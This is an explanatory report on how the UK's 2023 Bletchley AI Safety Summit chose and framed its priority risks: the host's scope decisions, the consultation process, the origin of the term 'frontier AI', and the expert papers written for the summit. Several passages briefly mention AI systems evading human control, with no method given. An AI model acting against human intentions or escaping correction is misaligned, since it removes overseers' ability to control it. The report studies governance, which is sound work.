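# Expert Roundtables at AI Safety Summits: How Catastrophic Risks Are Chosen and Framed

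## The AI summits and their expert roundtables

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 political leaders, ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society organisations attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

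On the first day, after an opening plenary, the participants split into eight roundtables, which were closed, chaired discussions among invited people on questions set by the host. Four examined the risks of the most advanced AI, one on each of these topics: deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons; sudden leaps in capabilities; the loss of human control; and the effects on society, from elections to inequality. The other four discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom chaired three of the roundtables, and the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a fourth. The remaining chairs came from research institutes and non-profit bodies, among them Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. The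 UK government published a few points from each roundtable the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), without attributing any to a named participant.

### The series so far

By the end of the Bletchley summit, delegates knew that South Korea and France would host the next two. India followed, and Switzerland has set the date for its own summit, as the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirms.

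| Date | Host | Official name | Main published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
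| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |

The summit series has no treaty or permanent secretariat. The host sets the agenda and has usually decided whom to invite, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a policy memo that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wrote before the Paris meeting. Its thirty authors include Yi Zeng, two employees of the AI company Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the summits' main scientific report. Organisers of the earlier summits also took part in the workshop behind the memo. As an insiders' account, it is a good source on who invited whom but less detached about how well the series has worked.

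Britain invited 27 other countries and the European Union to Bletchley. The same group met again for Seoul, whereas France expected more than 90 countries. The summit names in the table changed along with the guest lists, from safety to action to impact. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* attributes the changes of theme to the character of each host.

### What a summit publishes

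A summit produces five main kinds of text, which carry very different weight. They differ in who agreed to the wording and what, if anything, those people promised. They are easy to confuse because the host publishes most of them within a short time.

A consultation summary is the host's account of the conversations it held before a summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Summary of Pre Summit Engagement* reports talks with AI companies, other countries and bodies such as the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK hosted further sessions. Such a summary commits nobody, since the host chooses what to report and need not change its plans.

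An expert report draws its authority from the standing of its writers and reviewers. The UK government published one such report, the *Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Discussion Paper*, on 25 October 2023, a week before the delegates met at Bletchley. A panel of experts reviewed it, and the government attached a notice that it did not represent government policy. At the summit, the countries agreed to support a more ambitious "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, with an advisory panel that includes representatives of participating countries. This became the International AI Safety Report. Backing such a report is a much smaller step for a government than accepting its findings as a basis for law.

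The published points from the eight roundtables are chair's summaries, which record a discussion as the chair understood it. Officials went over them with the chair of each table, and the UK government published them as chair of the summit, stating that they were not British policy. The other participants did not sign them, so a reported "agreement" is evidence of what the chair heard and does not bind any government or company. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), also from Bletchley, is formally a chair's statement, but it records a plan that leaders of ten countries and the European Union worked out with ten companies on the second day, under which governments would take part in testing new models. China, which had joined the summit's declaration the day before, is not among the ten countries.

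A joint declaration signed by governments carries more political weight than anything else a summit produces, but it is not a treaty. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The signatories "affirm" and "resolve", and no court or inspector checks whether they follow through. A text that both the United States and China can accept will also tend to be general. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, has even weaker wording. Its endorsers mostly "take note" of initiatives that they describe as voluntary. The embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers, including two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91.

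Company commitments are promises from the firms that build AI systems. Seven developers published safety policies shortly before Bletchley. At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to present frameworks for managing risk by the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues consider this Seoul's key outcome and the first agreement of its kind to cover such a wide geographical area. These promises are often more concrete than anything in a declaration, but they are voluntary. Several participants at Bletchley had already argued that such commitments would eventually need a basis in law.

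### The terms of the debate

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Introduction*, written for the first summit, acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition and defined it broadly as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. That definition covers almost any harm, but another term, "frontier AI", narrowed the summit's scope.

The British government defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the best models of the day. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the summit for the prime minister, repeats this definition for a general audience in *What does the future of AI look like?* In 2023 the term chiefly meant large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. The British discussion paper left out powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold,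 which predicts the structure of proteins. The governments' declaration at Bletchley also covers specialised systems if their capabilities are comparably dangerous.

The definition is relative, so the models it covers change with every major release, and those the delegates discussed in 2023 would not qualify today. In July 2023, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained of a moving target that leaves existing models outside regulation (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*). The definition then in circulation came from four AI companies and covered only models that *exceed* the best existing ones. The British government's wording, "match or exceed", also covers the best existing models, which partly answers the complaint. It still excludes older and weaker systems, however many people they affect.

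Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the collapse of critical systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Press coverage often wrongly treats the two as the same. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but their declaration does not use the word "existential".

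People usually describe two routes to such a catastrophe, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example by breaking into a power company's network. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Clifford calls these the two biggest potential risks for the global community.

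Present harms are those that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or sound) and unfair automated decisions about jobs or housing. They overlap with frontier risks. The Bletchley Declaration lists deceptive content among the problems of AI in general, and disinformation among those that frontier systems may amplify. Much of the disagreement over the summits is about whether ministers should spend their time on present harms or frontier risks.

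### Agenda setting and framing

Political scientists have two established concepts for what happens when some threats reach the top of a summit and others do not.

Agenda setting is the process by which some problems gain officials' attention and others do not. John Kingdon's standard definition, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, is that the agenda consists of the subjects to which officials "are paying some serious attention at any given time". The same textbook uses Roger Cobb and Charles Elder's distinction between two kinds of agenda. The systemic agenda contains every issue that people in a political community commonly think deserves public attention and lies within the government's authority. The institutional agenda contains the far fewer items that are explicitly up for active consideration. For example, researchers had debated loss of control over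 AI for years, and it gained a place on an institutional agenda when the Bletchley summit gave it its own session, chaired by Singapore's minister for communications.

Policymakers' attention is scarce, and merit alone does not decide which issues reach the agenda. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews four decades of research on how issues get there, much of which starts from Kingdon's account of three "streams". In the first, people come to recognise a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out possible solutions. The third is politics, including elections, interest groups and public moods. The streams run largely independently, and an issue gets onto the agenda when they meet during a brief "policy window". A crisis may open this window, or a policy entrepreneur (someone who invests effort in promoting an idea) may help to open it.

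The review also covers work by Johannesson and Qvist, who found that such entrepreneurs sometimes shape the setting in which others will decide, rather than waiting for a window. They do this by regulating who takes part, dividing up the subject so that fewer people scrutinise the contested parts, and moving in small steps. These tactics work best where the organisation is temporary and the procedure exceptional. AI summits fit that description fairly well, although this does not prove that any host used the tactics. Many issues that reach the agenda still never become policy.

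Framing is how an issue is presented once it is on the agenda. In the usual definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), framing an issue means selecting certain aspects of it and making them "more salient", or easier to notice and remember. A full frame defines a problem, identifies its causes, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Framing also works by omission, because drawing attention to one aspect draws it away from the rest.

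In the classic demonstration, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these subjects, 72 percent chose the first programme. Other subjects read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first. Only 22 percent of them chose the first programme.

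The Bletchley Declaration's frame has all four of Entman's elements. The problem is the particular danger at the frontier of AI. The causes are intentional misuse, unintended issues of control, and capabilities that nobody fully understands. The moral judgement is that developers of unusually powerful systems bear an especially strong responsibility, and the remedies are testing, evaluation and shared research. The governments also called fairness, bias and privacy critically important, but they welcomed the work of other forums on those subjects and kept the summit's own forward agenda for frontier risk. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the result as bringing long-term risks to the forefront of the safety discussion. Entman warns, however, that a frame researchers find in a text may have no influence on its readers.

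### Where the choice is made

Several steps shape the list of threats in a summit's published statement: the host sets the scope of the meeting, officials consult, experts write reports, participants talk, and someone drafts the text. Any of these steps could in principle be the one that puts cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control ahead of other risks.

The experts at Bletchley did not draw up the list of risks at the roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme*, dated 16 October 2023, already included the sessions on misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, under the same titles that the chairs' summaries used sixteen days later. Participants could still argue about how serious each risk was and what to do about it. This leaves open who decides the list of threats, at which step, and how the list affects what governments do afterwards.

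## How the host sets the scope and what consultation can change

The British government fixed the subject of the Bletchley summit between late May and late September 2023. Most of its formal consultation came afterwards, too late to influence that choice.

### The sequence of decisions in 2023

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It still listed present and extreme harms together. The government was in no hurry to act on either at home. In March it had announced a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation, which Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described as "keenly light touch".

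About a week after the meeting, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Next came Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three companies at Sunak's meeting. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

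A government text had already mentioned existential threats before this statement appeared, which suggests that the summit did not originate with it. Hassabis also briefed Sunak during 2023 on whether AI posed such a threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, dated the change even earlier. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports him saying that Sunak began to sound the alarm in earnest only after an open letter from technology leaders in March.

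Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Biden at the White House. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the experts' warning from the previous week and the meeting with the company heads. It includes endorsements from executives of five companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty) and none from a university or civil society group. It also reports that Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI, so the summit had an economic purpose from the start.

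The summit's stated subject narrowed over the summer. In June the summit was to consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". In the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, published on 24 August, the wording was "especially at the frontier of development". On 4 September the government limited the summit to risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse, giving the example of the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity.

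The same announcement set out five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
- a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- areas for joint safety research, including the testing of models and new standards;
- a demonstration of how safe development allows the world to use AI for good.

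Ministers wrote that these objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering" and would frame the discussion at the summit. The only consultation event they described was a roundtable with civil society groups the week before. Parliament heard of the objectives after they were published, in a statement on 19 September (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

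The document that defined the scope followed on 25 September. The four official partner events took place after that, on 11, 12, 17 and 25 October. The government published the programme on 16 October, before the last two of these events. Three days later, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". So by the time the Royal Society held the last partner event, officials had chosen the sessions and were negotiating the wording of the result.

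### How the scope document selects risks

The UK government set out the scope in *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covers types of system first and then harms. The government believed the most dangerous capabilities lie at the frontier of general-purpose AI and in a few specialised systems, where a "small set of potential harms" is most likely to arise. From this set it picked misuse and loss of control for particular attention. Its examples of misuse included biological attacks, cyberattacks, interference with critical systems and the development of dangerous technologies.

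Misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation fell outside this focus. The government denied that it was minimising them and considered them "best addressed" by existing international processes and by each country's own policy. Internationally, it named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that supports applied research) and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

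This reasoning combines two tests: whether a harm comes mainly from the most capable systems, and whether somebody else is already working on it. Misinformation could pass the first test, because the government conceded that wider societal risks arise from AI "both at the frontier and not", and a frontier model could produce convincing falsehoods in bulk. It is left off the priority list only because other forums are already working on it.

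The document also gives no estimate of how likely or severe any of the harms is, and no evidence that the chosen harms come mainly from frontier AI. The government's discussion paper, published a month later, does assemble evidence. The glossary oddly defines mass automation as software that completes tasks faster, more efficiently and more cheaply than people can, without mentioning job losses, which are the reason people worry about automation.

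The government had respectable reasons for choosing a narrow scope. It planned for about 100 participants over two days, and a meeting of that size can hardly settle discrimination, employment and biological weapons together. Joe White, the British technology envoy to the United States, told reporters, in an account carried by ITPro Today, that the prime minister chose existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of forums such as the G7. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill credited Sunak with attempting global leadership but noted complaints about a narrow list of participants and a doom-laden focus.

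However, the government applied its rule against duplication somewhat inconsistently. In June it had announced that in July the foreign secretary would convene the first UN Security Council briefing on AI and international peace and security, yet security risks stayed on the agenda at Bletchley. Although one briefing is much less than a standing programme of work, the government treated other bodies' activity as a reason to leave out bias but not weapons.

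Dividing a subject this way also resembles one of the tactics Johannesson and Qvist describe, although here the government acted openly and gave its reasons.

The UK government's change log for the document records a new date for an online question session, the consultation summary and the list of attendees, but no change of scope. The October programme was still slightly wider than the scope document. Its fourth roundtable, on the integration of frontier AI into society, listed election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. One of the eight sessions therefore included two of the three subjects that the government had left to other forums in September, but not the third, mass automation.

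### Whether the other forums could do the work

Sending a problem to another forum only helps if that forum has the authority and means to deal with it. The scope document contains no assessment of either.

Bias and discrimination already fell within the authority of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights. The Council was negotiating the first treaty on AI, which covered human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), Britain helped to build consensus during the drafting, so referring these issues to the Council was more than an excuse. But the treaty was still a draft in November 2023 and did not yet protect anyone.

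The G7's Hiroshima AI Process covered misinformation. According to the UK government's summary of the whole summit, G7 members had committed to projects on disinformation and election integrity. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers two days before the summit began, but compliance was voluntary and the group has only seven member countries.

Nobody had clearly taken on mass automation. The British summary links specific work at other bodies to human rights, disinformation and even military AI, but none to job losses. It presents the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as sources of evidence and policy guidance. Such advice can be useful, and Opinio Juris considers the OECD a reliable place for turning principles into practical frameworks, but the advice does not bind employers or governments.

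The domestic half of the arrangement was weaker still in Britain. The scope document pointed to the government's white paper on AI regulation, which proposed five principles and had drawn more than 400 responses. Ministers told Parliament that they would publish their answer to those responses later in the year, so that they could take account of the summit. The next step in the process to which they had referred present harms was therefore delayed until after a meeting about frontier risks. In the meantime, the department set up a central function to monitor AI risks, and the competition authority published a first review of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many products run. A new law was slow to follow, and GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the next government removed an AI bill from its legislative programme at the last minute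 in July 2024.

Other participants had done more to regulate AI at home. The European Union was completing a law that would ban the highest-risk uses and impose large penalties. On 30 October, two days before the summit, the White House issued an executive order that covered bias and job displacement as well as national security. The division of labour was most plausible for governments that already had strong domestic measures, which the host did not.

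The Bletchley summit could not bind anyone either, so it had no stronger means of dealing with weapons and loss of control. It could give a subject two days of attention from ministers and company heads, and it gave most of that attention to frontier risks.

### Where the term "frontier AI" came from

Because the scope depends on the word "frontier", critics asked where the term came from. After the programme appeared, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked him for a source. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) describes the search through dictionaries, newspapers and academic databases that this exchange prompted.

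The search found uses of the phrase from 2018, several of them in Chinese news. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported a Chinese minister's plans to train people for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic articles it found were published in 2019 by Chinese researchers writing on medicine and finance. In these texts, "frontier" meant little more than "advanced". The claim that OpenAI coined the phrase is therefore wrong as it stands, though the search covered only published texts and not what people were saying inside the laboratories.

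The association with danger is more recent. On 6 July 2023 Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, a few of them from OpenAI, published a paper on regulation that defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Four days later Anderljung and two colleagues wrote in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that such a model might, for example, design chemical weapons, exploit weaknesses in safety-critical software, produce persuasive disinformation at scale or evade human control. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with its own definition.

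The British government was using the word "frontier" before the July paper came out. Its June press release referred to "frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs". The government later picked up the paper's meaning too. When ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, the announcement used almost the same words as the Centre's post. By the end of that month, the scope document defined the term by capability alone and treated danger separately.

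Three of the Centre's four examples became summit priorities: weapons, attacks on software and loss of control. The government sent the fourth, misinformation, to other forums. The researchers' concept of frontier risk could include misinformation. However much of the vocabulary came from companies, the government chose to remove misinformation from the priorities.

### Who prepared the agenda

According to White, Sunak chose the focus himself. His two representatives, Clifford and Jonathan Black, then negotiated with other countries and with AI companies. Global Government Forum's *UK to host global AI safety summit* gives their backgrounds. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who start technology companies, and chaired the state's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Black was a fellow at Oxford and had served as Britain's "sherpa", the official who negotiates for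 the prime minister, at the G7 and the G20.

The third participant was the Taskforce. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, to lead it, and he reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its official job was research and model testing, but it was also directly linked to the summit through Clifford, who became vice-chair of its advisory board. Ministers told Parliament that his appointment was meant to unite the Taskforce's work with the summit preparations.

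The government had little AI expertise of its own. When Hogarth arrived, the science and technology department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report (2023). He recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profit groups that study AI risk. The Taskforce also arranged to work with outside organisations in the weeks before the summit, including ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, was to develop tests for AI's effects on society.

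The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated these connections and argued that the influence of large technology companies and of effective altruism explained the agenda. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most beneficial ways to help others, and many of its supporters prioritize risks from advanced AI. Byline Times published a shorter version of the investigation as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Laurie Clarke had made a related case in Politico, under a headline about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Sunak's plans. The AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the industry, later cited that article in arguing that concern about existential risk often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI.

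Much of what The Citizens set out is documented fact:

- Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI 30 million dollars in 2017, and he shared a home with its executive director at the time.
- Hassabis and another founder of DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Clifford's company.
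- David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping to plan the Taskforce's research, had received grants of about 2.3 million dollars from funders linked to the movement.
- Bengio's institute in Montreal had received several million dollars from Google.

The claim that these ties gave anyone control of the agenda is an inference. The Citizens produced no minutes, messages or witnesses showing that any of these people proposed a summit topic or had one removed, and it put much of its case as questions about why the government had chosen them. It profiled three of the advisory board's seven members. The other four were the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a senior doctor. A board with three security officials might well choose to focus on weapons and cyberattacks without influence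 from philanthropists.

The dates also count against the strongest version of the claim. The government announced the board on 7 September, three days after the objectives and more than three months after Sunak's joint statement with the company heads. Its members had time to comment on the scope document and may have given informal advice before the announcement, but the board could not have started the interest in existential risk.

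The claim that companies influenced the scope has better support, because the government itself published part of the evidence. Sunak discussed existential threats with three company heads two weeks before he announced the summit, and two of them endorsed the announcement. The companies therefore had early access that no civil society group is known to have had, but this does not prove that they wanted present harms left out or that Sunak would otherwise have chosen another subject.

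The government answered only part of the criticism. It had already disclosed, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools to make them safe. The Taskforce promised in its report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. According to Byline Times, the department did not reply when reporters asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

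Hassabis defended the focus on long-term risks, which he considered as important as bias and disinformation, and argued that discussion of AI at or above human level should not wait until the eve of its arrival. Two years later, Open Philanthropy answered similar accusations in the United States, with a spokesperson telling Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". In these replies, neither Hassabis nor the spokesperson addressed who had selected the advisers.

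### What the consultation collected

The four official partners each took a different theme. The Alan Turing Institute discussed British strengths in AI safety, the British Academy discussed AI for the public good, techUK covered opportunities and risks as the industry saw them, and the Royal Society covered risks across scientific disciplines. Because demand was high, officials and other partners added more sessions, bringing the total to 24 events, including roundtables for business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks. Hundreds of people took part, and ministers attended most of the events.

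The UK government published its summary of all this in late October. It must have come out on or after the 26th, because it mentions the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced that day. Delegates had less than a week to use it before the summit.

The summary opens with unusually broad disclaimers. A statement in it may represent many participants or "valuable insight from at least one". The organisers did not check whether participants shared a position or ask anyone for evidence. A reader cannot tell whether a worry came from one person or half the participants, or whether it rested on research. The method suits gathering ideas, but it cannot produce a ranking of risks.

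But the government also wrote that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks on the summit's agenda. That claim has little evidence to support it if nobody tested for a common view.

A comparison with the British Academy's own record shows what a summary can lose. The academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, held a private roundtable with the department on 12 October. Its note, *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), reports a direct criticism of the summit's emphasis, that "primarily spotlighting speculative, long-term risks" might weaken public confidence that anyone was attending to present ones, and so make people more pessimistic and fearful about AI. Participants recalled the backlash against genetically modified crops, which they blamed partly on poor engagement with the public. They also wanted regulators to have the expertise and powers to intervene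 quickly, and warned that a few companies might come to dominate AI.

The government's summary includes several of these points, including monopoly power and the value of social science, but omits the criticism of the summit's focus. It refers instead to "additional potential risks" that participants "also highlighted", which presents an objection to the agenda as an addition to it.

### What happened to four of the points

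Deepfakes were the easiest subject to fit into the summit's scope. Participants named them, together with disinformation, as a present danger that better AI could make worse and that might threaten democracy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) noted that deepfakes also featured in the papers the government issued before the summit. The Bletchley roundtable summaries do not use the word, although the description of the session on society included election disruption. The summary of the whole summit refers to false narratives that damage people's credibility and threaten elections, and mentions the G7's work on disinformation. Several delegates asked for action against election interference, which the host listed among matters for later meetings.

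The consultation recorded concern that AI creates and perpetuates discrimination, and the programme of 16 October named bias as a topic for the fourth roundtable. In the summaries that the UK government published on 1 November, the description of that session no longer mentioned bias. The points below it include threats to fairness and equality, but they mention bias explicitly only as a global problem that AI might help to solve. The summary of the whole summit restores discrimination to the list of current harms. More usefully, it includes bias among the subjects that the new AI Safety Institute would explore, which gave an official body with staff responsibility for the concern, though no particular project on it yet.

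Concern about jobs almost disappeared. In August, Global Government Forum still expected the summit to cover automation. Participants in the consultation, particularly from the creative industries, feared for employment even where companies deployed AI safely. Neither the eight session descriptions nor the points from the roundtables mention work. The host's summary of the summit comes closest, but it discusses the skills people need to "benefit from the newly created jobs" rather than the loss of existing ones.

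The call for a shared review of the evidence was the most successful proposal from the consultation. According to the consultation summary, a common theme was the need for a clearer picture of the risks, a synthesis of the world's evidence would bring "significant benefit", and Britain would be well placed to lead it. Within days, the participating countries had agreed to support such a report, led by Bengio. The proposal matched the first of the objectives published on 4 September, which already called for a shared understanding of frontier risks. The government also described the "significant benefit" in its own voice, without attributing the view to any participant. Ministers may have taken the idea from the events, or they may have found support there for a plan of their own. A later statement to UK Parliament mentions both the feedback and the report, without crediting one to the other.

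The four cases suggest that consultation helps most when a proposal serves an objective the host has already chosen. A concern outside those objectives can still get a mention, a place in a side session or a referral elsewhere, and the least convenient one may be recast in more positive terms. If consultation had a larger effect anywhere, it was most likely on the fourth roundtable, which brought elections and bias back onto the programme after the scope document had set them aside. Two partner events took place before the programme appeared, but so did weeks of negotiation with other governments, and the White House was then preparing its own order on bias and displaced workers. The change could have come from the consultation or from those governments.

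The consultation left misuse and loss of control at the centre of the agenda, and its design made a different outcome very unlikely. For the consultation to affect the choice of risks, the government would have had to hold the events before publishing the objectives, ask participants to compare risks and give evidence, and report how many held each view.

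## How expert reports and surveys draw up the list of risks

The consultation did not establish which risks experts considered most serious. There are better ways to find out. Officials can consult specialists while writing papers, scientists from many countries can review the evidence together, as they do for the International AI Safety Report, or a research team can survey hundreds of experts. These methods produce different lists because somebody has to decide how far ahead to look, what counts as severe and how to handle disagreement among experts.

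### The papers written for Bletchley

The UK government's discussion paper names no authors but lists eight reviewers: Bengio, Christiano, Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. They were a more mixed group than critics of the summit might expect. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. But the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration", and a reviewer can correct a claim in a draft more easily than change the draft's subject.

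The writers state that they concentrate on evidence for risks and leave many risks out, and they acknowledge that some experts consider the dangers overstated. They also write that the government believes more research into AI risk is needed and that the paper explains why, even though the paper carries a notice that it does not represent government policy. It is best read as a case for studying the risks, since the writers did not set out to compare how large they are. Oddly, the "overarching risk" they name is a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits.

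The discussion paper has three annexes. The first, *Future risks of frontier AI*, comes from the Government Office for Science, which works for the UK government's chief scientific adviser. Its officials reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Unlike most of the consultation events, this work came early enough to influence the choice of risks, though the annex does not show whether it did.

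The acknowledgements list seven people from Google DeepMind, including Hassabis, and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also list Stilgoe, who later complained that the industry had set the agenda, and officials from bodies ranging from GCHQ to the Food Standards Agency. The officials kept some distance from the companies, warning that many experts who predict the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) have a commercial interest in it. Some of the experts they consulted expected it as early as 2025, others as late as 2070 or never.

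The officials expected future risks to fall into eight categories:

- new capabilities for malicious people;
- misapplication by people who mean no harm;
- poor performance, for example biased decisions;
- unintended outcomes when AI systems interact with one another;
- effects that arise from society, politics and the economy;
- loss of human control;
- overreliance on AI that people cannot later undo;
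- public concern that prevents people from enjoying the benefits.

The list includes both of the summit's priorities, misuse and loss of control, but the officials did not place them above the other six. They warned that a focus on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". The experts' paper therefore supports including both threats but gives little support for putting them first.

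The officials concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, and added that many experts considered it very unlikely, with few plausible routes. Almost any poorly understood danger would pass that test, so passing it is a reason to keep a risk on the list but does not help a minister rank it. The officials also do not say how many experts they mean by "many experts", which could be fifteen or forty of the fifty.

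### Old risks and new ones

The second annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, has a much shorter horizon of about 18 months. It covers generative AI (systems that create text, images or other content) and excludes military uses. It is based on intelligence assessments as well as published research and expert advice.

They also defined their probability terms numerically. "Unlikely" means a probability of 25 to 35 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. Readers can disagree with a judgement stated this way and check it later, which is hard with a phrase like "many experts".

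Their main judgement was that, up to 2025, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, although it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They based this on what different attackers could do with the technology. Criminals would produce more and better scams, ransomware and cloned voices, but were less likely to succeed in creating novel malicious software. Terrorists might get help with propaganda, recruitment and planning, but would still need physical materials for a sophisticated attack.

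The assessment ordered the risks differently from the summit. It ranked digital risks first for both likelihood and impact, and these included fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as well as cyberattacks. It forecast that risks to politics and society would become just as significant by 2025. Of the six most significant risks it described, one was help with weapons and two concerned public trust in information and political influence. Loss of control was not among the six.

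The time horizon explains much of this. Existing crimes are bound to dominate a list that covers only 18 months, because criminals already have the motive, the victims and most of the tools. Dangers that depend on much more capable systems can only appear on a list that covers a longer period. The annex and the summit agenda could therefore both be reasonable, but the government never said which horizon should be used to choose what ministers discuss.

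### The 2030 scenarios and their revision

To look further ahead, the same office wrote scenarios, which are stories about possible futures that officials use to test their plans. The third annex, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), describes how the office made them. The first annex had already included short versions in time for the summit.

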